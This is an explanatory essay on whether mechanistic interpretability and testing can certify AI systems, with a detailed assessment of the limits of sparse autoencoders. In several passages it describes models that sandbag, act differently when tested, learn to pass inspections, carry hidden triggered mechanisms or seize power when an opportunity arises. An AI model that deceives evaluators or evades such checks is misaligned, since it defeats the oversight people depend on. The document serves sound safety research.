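# What mechanistic interpretability researchers say about certifying AI systems

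## What a certificate would have to show, and what the field's 2025 review concluded

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process sets the weights, rather than an engineer writing them, by adjusting them over many examples until the network does its task well. The developers who run that process almost never know what method the network has learned. The large language models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks.

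An early hope in the field was to show that a model is safe by inspecting its internal workings. Certification here means a claim, justified well enough to permit high-stakes use, that a model will not behave in a specified harmful way. It does not imply an official scheme. Most testing is behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. White-box evaluation also uses the model's weights or internal computations.

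### Features, parts and descriptions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers think these lists carry features, units of content such as "this passage is in French" or "the speaker is hesitating", though the field has no agreed formal definition of the term. A single position in the list tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than there are positions in the list. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, which is a pattern spread over the whole list, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

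*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into simpler parts. They then describe what activates each part and what it changes later in the network. Finally, they validate each description by checking whether it predicts what the network does, for instance when they switch that part off.

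Guessing from how a person would do the task is a poor substitute for these steps. One small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using the Fourier transform, a method from wave analysis, and researchers understood how it worked only after taking it apart. Some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Descriptions also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. When people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a direction in BERT, an older language model, they gave the direction very different meanings depending on which collection the texts came from.

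A second approach starts with a concept instead of a part of the network. Researchers choose a concept, such as whether a statement is false, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the network's activations. Probes are easy to build, but they can find only what researchers thought to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but does not show that the network uses it.

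### Four claims about a model

A team that has done some of this work on a model might go on to claim any of the following, each harder to support than the one before:

1. This model shows a warning sign.
2. This particular mechanism is absent from the model.
3. The model contains no mechanism for deliberate harm.
4. A stated property holds for every input in a stated set, and here is the proof.

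A team needs only one good finding to raise a warning, which it can get with a crude tool and without examining most of the network. If the tool finds nothing, the team can't conclude much unless it knows how often the tool would have detected a real problem.

To say that a mechanism is absent, a team has to know that it looked everywhere the mechanism could be. If researchers could identify every component of a network, even rough descriptions might let them see that none of the components concerns biological weapons. This idea is called enumerative safety. Ruling out deliberate harm in general requires the same complete coverage, plus descriptions good enough to recognise a harmful mechanism that nobody named beforehand. Formal verification replaces inspection with mathematical proof, as engineers sometimes do for safety-critical software. The order reflects how much a team must show, not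 how useful the result is, since a proof of a trivial property would be rigorous but useless to a regulator.

A certificate is a claim that a danger is absent, so a warning sign can justify refusing one but never granting one. If the feared harm is easy to name, such as a chatbot giving out weapon recipes, it might be enough to show that the mechanism for that harm is absent. But an AI agent that works unsupervised for long periods with access to money or infrastructure could do harm in ways that nobody listed. Certifying that agent by inspection would require showing that it has no mechanism for deliberate harm of any kind, or proving a property broad enough to rule out the same harms. Even showing that no such mechanism exists would not rule out accidents, because a model can cause damage by mistake without containing anything one would call a mechanism for harm.

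### Why a clean record falls short

The obvious way to avoid all this work is to test the model many times and count the failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians take the 95% upper bound on *p* to be the largest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). *CORE-RL* (2026), a work on certifying control policies learned by trial and error, applies the same formula at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough to put the failure rate below 5%.

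After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. That would be excellent for a spelling checker, but a model that takes a million actions a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate, and the clean test record would not rule it out. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes roughly three million clean trials, and one in a billion takes three billion.

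Testers have limited budgets, so some harms are too rare for this method. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a theorem. For a fixed rule about what counts as harm and a maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harms cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge who also flags borderline outputs will record more events, which may raise the rate enough for testing to be informative. This is only a partial solution, because the testers learn more about borderline outputs and still have to argue from those to the harm they care about.

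The bound also depends on later inputs resembling the tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives testers a rule for when to stop. They run the system on randomly drawn inputs and keep a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a failure they have not yet seen. When the bound drops below a preset threshold, they stop and release the system, and the method controls the probability that they stopped too early. In the simplest case, all inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Customers who find new uses for a model after release, or attackers who search for its weak points, do not draw from that distribution.

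The last condition, which is specific to AI, is that the model must not act differently when it is being tested. Sharkey and colleagues name several behaviours that a study of inputs and outputs may miss, including sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on evaluations. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, especially where training rewards a model for seeming to have some property during an evaluation. More tests do not fix this, because if a model infers that it is being tested and always switches to the same policy, every result reflects that policy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that no combination of tests can then extract more information about the model's safety than the policy reveals. Ten thousand trials would precisely measure how the model acts in tests but leave its behaviour elsewhere unknown.

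### Amodei's case for an independent check

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, built much of his argument for interpretability on this weakness of behavioural evidence. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which he published in April 2025, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may teach you something, but you would not rely on it. The same opacity hampers people who suspect danger, since nobody can catch a model planning a deception. Amodei thought this was one reason the debate over such risks was so polarised, with some people finding the theoretical arguments compelling and others laughable.

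Amodei also gave more ordinary reasons. Developers find jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, only one at a time and by chance. Firms keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot set limits on its errors. His long-run aim was a check-up, like a brain scan, that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, address the problems with further training, and scan again. As early evidence, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

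The essay's most useful point for certification is in a footnote, where Amodei proposed that interpretability should serve as a test set for alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match its developers' intentions. A test set is data that engineers hold back from training so that they can measure performance on examples that did not influence the model. Training may teach a model to look aligned, and an inspection that had no part in the training would be an independent check. Developers should therefore be very reluctant to train a model directly on what the inspection finds, because the model could then learn to pass the inspection as well. Even repeatedly scanning a model and fixing what the scan finds gradually leaks the test into the training and makes later scans less independent, so Amodei advised developers to limit how often they do this.

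Amodei said Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems would provide very good warning signs, but it would not show that nothing harmful remains, and Amodei did not claim that it would. He bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too late, since he thought extremely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because it was not clear what a law should ask companies to do. He openly said that Anthropic had a commercial interest in interpretability, which it hoped to sell to industries that especially value explanations.

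### The standing of the 2025 review

Sharkey and colleagues released their review as a preprint in January 2025, three months before Amodei's essay. Its 29 listed authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several smaller organisations, which makes it about as broad a statement as the field has produced. Sharkey and colleagues explain that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, synthesised the authors' views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and that the text does not necessarily reflect the opinion of any individual author or employer.

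The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in September 2025. It makes the same judgements as the preprint about what the methods could already do, but two additions make it more cautious about the long run. The preprint's conclusion mentions challenges that remain before the field can achieve many of its ambitious goals, and the journal version adds "if they can be achieved". A new passage also says that complete reverse engineering of very large networks may fail altogether, because the parts could turn out to be too complex or too numerous for anyone to use.

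### What the review found ready, and what it did not

Sharkey and colleagues were most optimistic about finding warning signs. They judged white-box evaluations "likely feasible today", despite the known defects of the methods for splitting networks into parts. They reason that an evaluator looking for trouble can use an imprecise tool. It may be hard, for example, to tell a feature that merely recognises deception in a text from a mechanism that makes the model deceive. A tool that flags both will raise false alarms, but it will also catch the dangerous case. The evaluator also doesn't have to explain the whole network, since descriptions of the parts that are active in worrying situations may be enough. They add that such approaches struggle to confirm that the features they have learned cover every worrying pattern of reasoning. An evaluator can look for warning signs without that confirmation,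 but would need it to claim that there are none.

The 2025 review judged the understanding needed to prove nontrivial properties of large, general models to be "well beyond the current capabilities" of the field. It said near-term methods might be able to show that a model lacks one specific behaviour, but broader claims of absence would require substantial progress in both decomposing models and describing their parts.

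The field's 2025 review found that interpretability had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading AI systems safer. Developers still trained, tested and debugged those systems mostly with techniques that do not depend on understanding their internals. Interpretability methods did not outperform methods that treat the model as a black box, and researchers had too often mistaken their hypotheses for conclusions. The review still argued that a method can add something to its rivals without outperforming them. It called auditing for unsafe reasoning the natural focus for the field, because perhaps no other research area even attempts to understand the mechanisms behind a model's decisions.

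The review closes with a warning about false assurance. The technical danger is that an adversary can train a model so that attribution methods, which estimate how much each piece of an input contributed to a result, display whatever explanation the adversary wants. Some researchers doubt that such contrived cases reveal much about ordinary use, but a certificate would have to hold up against people with a reason to cheat. The political danger is that companies publish selectively and often have money at stake, and modest scientific progress is easy to oversell.

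Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a 2023 submission by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to a UK House of Lords committee. The firm conceded that advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but asserted that recent advances "have resolved this issue". The review calls the claim false and describes it as lobbying against AI regulation. The firm had also made the claim in an open letter to President Biden. The journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author reported in *Lies and deception* that the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", and that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted it.

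*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that the programmer John Carmack, who signed the letter, said he had not proofread it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect". The website's authors, who are deeply pessimistic about interpretability's progress, knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

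## How sparse autoencoders work and how far their results can be trusted

Most researchers split a model into parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained on the model's activations. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions latents rather than features because a direction may not match anything the model uses.

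### How an SAE turns an activation into latents

The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every latent. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths. In simplified notation, the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline is:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

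*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *z* lists the strengths, *x̂* is the reconstruction, ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and each column of *D* is one latent's direction. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses its weight, λ. Nobody supplies labels or a list of features to look for.

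Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, but its activations contain only two numbers. The features' directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that an SAE has found exactly these directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with *b* and *c* set to zero.

| Active features | Activation | Strengths of A, B, C | Reconstruction |
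|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The SAE recovers a feature's strength exactly when no other feature is active. When A and B are active together, the encoder halves both strengths because their directions overlap. When all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is identical to one with no features. The method therefore depends on few features being active at once.

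The example also shows why the loss needs a penalty. Because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel, strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 reconstruct (1, 0) just as well as 1, 0 and 0. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 for the first set and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only A. The penalty also distorts the result slightly, because reducing A's strength from 1 to 0.95 lowers the total loss further. Gao and colleagues avoid this distortion with a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

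Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Because there are so many latents, researchers usually have a language model label them. It reads passages where a latent was strongly active and proposes a description. The researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to identify where the latent is active.

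### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure how much an SAE misses, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much worse it predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million latents. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. An older measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. The same SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of roughly 94% to 98% on the older measure, which cannot be converted into a share of training compute.

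An inspector who read every latent would still miss the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. This error seems to be systematic, whereas random noise might have been acceptable. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of the error's size and direction from the original activation.

Some of the information SAEs miss is relevant to safety. For *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained two probes to detect harmful requests, one on the model's real activations and the other on an SAE's reconstructions of them. On unfamiliar kinds of request, the probe trained on reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone certifying a model from the SAE's latents alone would have to explain why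 nothing dangerous could be in what the SAE leaves out.

### Latents with gaps

Even when the reconstruction is good, latents don't match features one to one. A feature with one latent in a small dictionary may have several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting makes an inventory of features longer but doesn't necessarily make it wrong, since an inspector who finds both latents can treat them as one.

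Feature absorption is a more serious problem. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mark words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a simple probe could read its first letter from the activation. A second latent, specific to "short", carried the first-letter information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the second latent, that latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

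This arrangement lowers the training loss. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can include the S direction in the "short" latent and activate one latent where it would otherwise need two. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so making an SAE wider does not solve the problem.

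If the latent marked deception instead of the letter S, it could respond to nearly every example an inspector tried and still miss one kind of lie because a narrower latent had absorbed it. The first latent's activations would not reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern and name deceptive behaviour as a case where users need to be confident that latents track the behaviour fully.

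The dictionary also depends on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format have them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A certificate based on a dictionary would therefore be weakest in situations unlike the training text, where an inspector most needs it.

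### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random start and matched up their latents. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 latents had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% did. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so each run had missed features that another run found. An older type of SAE, trained with the sparsity penalty, gave more consistent results than TopK SAEs.

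A 2026 follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues), makes this look less serious for ordinary research. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and matching rules differ. The latents that almost never reappeared mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often.

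They also found that the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently, so these latents were not simply noise. An inspector could perhaps describe the region as a whole instead of its individual latents. But a small average effect on predictions offers little reassurance for certification, because a mechanism that stays inactive until a rare trigger would also have almost no effect on average.

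### Good scores from random networks

The usual quality scores can fail to reveal that an SAE's dictionary is unreliable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing, so its latents cannot reflect learned computation. Yet in many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions of these latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models.

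The SAEs did find differences between the trained models and the random networks. The random networks' latents mostly responded to one or a few specific words, whereas latents in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may pass on structure already present in the text, which the SAE then describes correctly. The score does not distinguish this structure from what the model has learned, so a high score would be poor evidence in a certificate.

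Korznikov and colleagues studied the same question in 2026 by making parts of the SAE itself random. In some versions they froze either the encoder or the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, since training could still redirect about a third of each direction's squared length. Even so, the results show that an SAE can get close to the standard scores of a fully trained one when parts of it are random or barely trained.

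The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which ones an SAE recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, while a safety inspector would often be looking for something rare.

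### Tests against simpler methods

Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page, and built both probes on SAE latents and ordinary probes on the raw activations. They chose conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

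The researchers imagined a practitioner who has a set of ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the set improved results on fresh data. This avoided overstating the probes' performance by picking the best of many after the fact. Adding SAE probes made no consistent difference. Under standard conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

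When the probes could use every word in a prompt instead of only the last, the SAE's win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes had an equally good way of combining words. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing in this way when they looked hard for a strong competing method. Newer SAE designs have not done much better. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that beat earlier ones on one benchmark but improved only marginally on these 113 datasets.

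Smith and colleagues ran a test more relevant to certification. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma chat model, some disguised with jailbreaks, then tested the probes on requests from other datasets with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text to be repeated in capitals. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

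Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not test whether an SAE has decomposed a model correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiments tested an idea that is not specific to SAEs, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs should still be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not capture it with a few latents.

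Researchers can test SAEs more cleanly on artificial data, where they know the true features and a perfect dictionary would have a latent for each. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary probes scored 0.974 at detecting the most common features, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, while the best SAE scored about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples. But because the features were known to be in the data, the SAE's lower score can't be explained by researchers looking for a human concept that wasn't there.

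### Plausible descriptions and average cases

Even if an SAE produced the right parts, an inspector would still need correct descriptions of them, and a false description can look convincing. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a component responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description saying that it responded to every "stop" scored highly because the scoring method barely penalized overly broad descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was very good at identifying Italian places, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an inspector searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

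Researchers can check a description by intervening in the model, but the result depends on how they intervene. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers believe performs a particular task. The best-known example, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". To test this circuit, researchers replaced the output of each component outside it with an average over similar sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

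In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. When they replaced the connections between components instead of the components' whole outputs, the typical score rose well above 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched GPT-2 on average because sentences where it overshot offset sentences where it fell short.

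An average may be enough for a scientist who wants a general idea of how a model completes such sentences, but a certificate has to hold for the individual inputs that could cause harm. A circuit that fits only on average is weak evidence about those inputs. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, though the circuit could still fit worse on sentences that weren't tested.

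### Where SAEs help

*Position* (2025), a paper defending SAEs, points out that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. It argues that SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

Smith and colleagues had one such success in an otherwise disappointing project. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, and weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using ordinary probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent for ungrammatical sentences to find many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but later found that an ordinary probe could also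 reveal them.

Marks sees more value in using SAEs to change what a classifier relies on. He and his colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies from relying on gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words, a much simpler method, later worked well on the same task. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where suitable labelled data are hard to obtain.

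A hypothesis drawn from an SAE is useful even if the dictionary is incomplete, because researchers can test it by other means, as they did with the question marks. If the SAE turns up nothing, they have nothing to test, and the feature they are looking for may be missing from the dictionary or absorbed into another latent. Marks, who was content with approximate tools from the start, wrote that people who had seen SAEs as a stepping stone to enumerative safety "probably do have a big update to make".

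## Whether a complete list of parts, or a proof, could rule out danger

Enumerative safety was proposed before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wrote that they wanted reason to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They did not know how to show this, but thought a complete list of the model's features would be a promising tool.

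### The argument for a complete list

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, described the goal in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He wants to be able to say that in every situation the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. If *S* is the set of all those situations and *D*(*s*) means "the model deliberately does X in situation *s*", the claim is:

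∀*s* ∈ *S*: ¬*D*(*s*)

Nobody can check this by trying the situations one at a time. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. Olah's best guess was to replace the claim about situations with one about features. If *F* is the set of the model's features, the new claim is:

¬∃*f* ∈ *F*: *f* takes part in the model deliberately doing X

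The set *F* may be very large, but it is finite. At one second each, an inspector could get through the 16 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary in about six months. A complete list would also cover situations nobody has imagined, because the model would have to use some of the listed features in those situations too.

In his note *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. He added that it was very unclear how to capture the word "deliberate" in a formal claim.

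Superposition was the obstacle that worried him most. If every neuron, meaning a single position in certain layers' activations, stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw two ways to get such a list when features overlap, and thought researchers might combine them. One is to train models without superposition, which they expected to be achievable but to make the models perform much worse. The other is to take an ordinary model and work out the feature directions afterwards, as researchers try to do with SAEs, but nobody knows in advance how many features there are.

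The argument works only if the list is complete, the labels are correct, and the danger is visible in the parts. The reconstruction errors, absorbed features and unstable dictionaries of SAEs are all evidence against the list being complete.

### What small labelling errors add up to

Suppose researchers somehow had a complete list of a model's features, and 100 of them mattered for danger. If an inspector recognised each of those 100 with 99% reliability, and the errors were independent, the chance of recognising all of them would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require the inspector to miss no more than about one dangerous feature in 10,000.

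A second, equally good inspector would achieve this if its mistakes were fully independent of the first's, since both would then miss the same feature only once in 10,000 times. But at this scale the inspectors would be AI models, and two models trained on similar text might well overlook the same things. Somebody would also have to check the false alarms, and an inspector that wrongly flagged 1% of 16 million harmless features would produce 160,000 of them.

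The example is somewhat pessimistic, because a dangerous mechanism probably uses several features, and recognising one of them might lead researchers to the rest. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can recognise danger from a single feature.

### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, thought the strategy was bound to fail. His main objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is that features are not good or bad in themselves. A model with a feature that responds to guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. He compares features to atoms, because the danger of individual atoms is a poor guide to the danger of the substance they form.

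Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this in a footnote. They concede that showing a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature "isn't quite what we want", because any model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour. They suggest showing instead that such features play no part in particular circuits. For example, a model might use its feature for lying to follow the plot of a novel, and an inspector would check that the feature doesn't influence what the model tells its users about its own work.

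Segerie considers checking circuits instead of features to be the same strategy. Checking circuits does address the gun example, since the inspector looks at what the model uses the feature for. But it makes the list much longer. Sixteen million features form more than 100 trillion possible pairs, and a circuit can involve many more than two features.

Segerie also argues that the dangerous properties of a model are broad abilities, such as hacking or awareness of its own situation. Situational awareness might consist of knowing the date, the location and what the user needs. None of these would alarm an inspector, and a model without them would be less useful. He adds that a system can be deceptive even if none of its parts is, because the deception comes from how the parts interact with each other and with the world. Some of the relevant reasoning may also be outside the network, since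 a model can look up a recipe and follow it without containing the recipe itself.

He quotes a related point from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. A model that would seize power if it could may have no plan to do so until the chance arises, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. An inspector would have to recognise danger in the model's general abilities to plan and pursue goals, which a useful agent also needs. This seems to me the most serious problem for certifying an autonomous agent, since better dictionaries would not solve it.

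A certificate that covers "all features" also needs a definition of "feature", because without one nobody can say whether the list is complete. Olah told his audience that he had no compelling definition, and argued that mathematicians often make progress while still confused about their terms. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it doesn't give a certifier a way to check the list.

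### Replies about scale, and a narrower claim

One of Olah's two ideas for coping with the number of features is that they come in families. Some neurons in language models seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, so an inspector could learn the pattern once instead of examining every combination. He compares this to a large database, which people can understand because it has a structure. But a family helps a certifier only if its members behave alike, and a harmful exception could look like an ordinary member.

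Olah's other idea is to have AI systems do the inspecting. He would rather have humans do it if possible, partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because he doubts whether people should trust one AI to audit another. He thinks there are probably ways around this problem, though many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. That would undermine Amodei's hope for an independent check.

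The field's 2025 review suggested that researchers might show that a model lacks a specific body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. This narrower claim avoids several of Segerie's objections. It does not matter whether a feature recognises something or acts on it, because the model should not have the knowledge for either purpose. But the claim still requires a complete list of the model's parts, and it would give little assurance about a model that can search the internet or work out the missing steps from general biology.

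### Two newer routes to completeness

SAEs split up activations, and always leave something out. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, train a set of components that add up to the network's original weights:

*W* ≈ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

Training also favours simple components and solutions in which the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that is easier to scale. It learns which components matter for each input, weakens the others by random amounts, and checks that the output stays the same.

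The components add up to the whole network, so the list leaves out very little of it, which is an advantage over SAEs. But how the weights are divided depends on the inputs used in training, so a mechanism that those inputs never trigger could be scattered across several components. Both papers report tests only on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Commercial language models are far larger, and their mechanisms are mostly unknown.

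Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers may not need a new decomposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. If he is right, the list of neurons would serve much of the purpose that Elhage and colleagues had in mind for a list of features.

Cammarata had helped find some of the evidence that convinced people otherwise. A well-known neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. After that, 99 to 100% of the neurons in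 the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost none there before.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and roughly 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He explains many of the odd combinations of things that neurons detect as the result of gradual growth. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

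He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Even if the percentages are taken at face value, a certifier would still have a lot to explain. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2 to 4% of its poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

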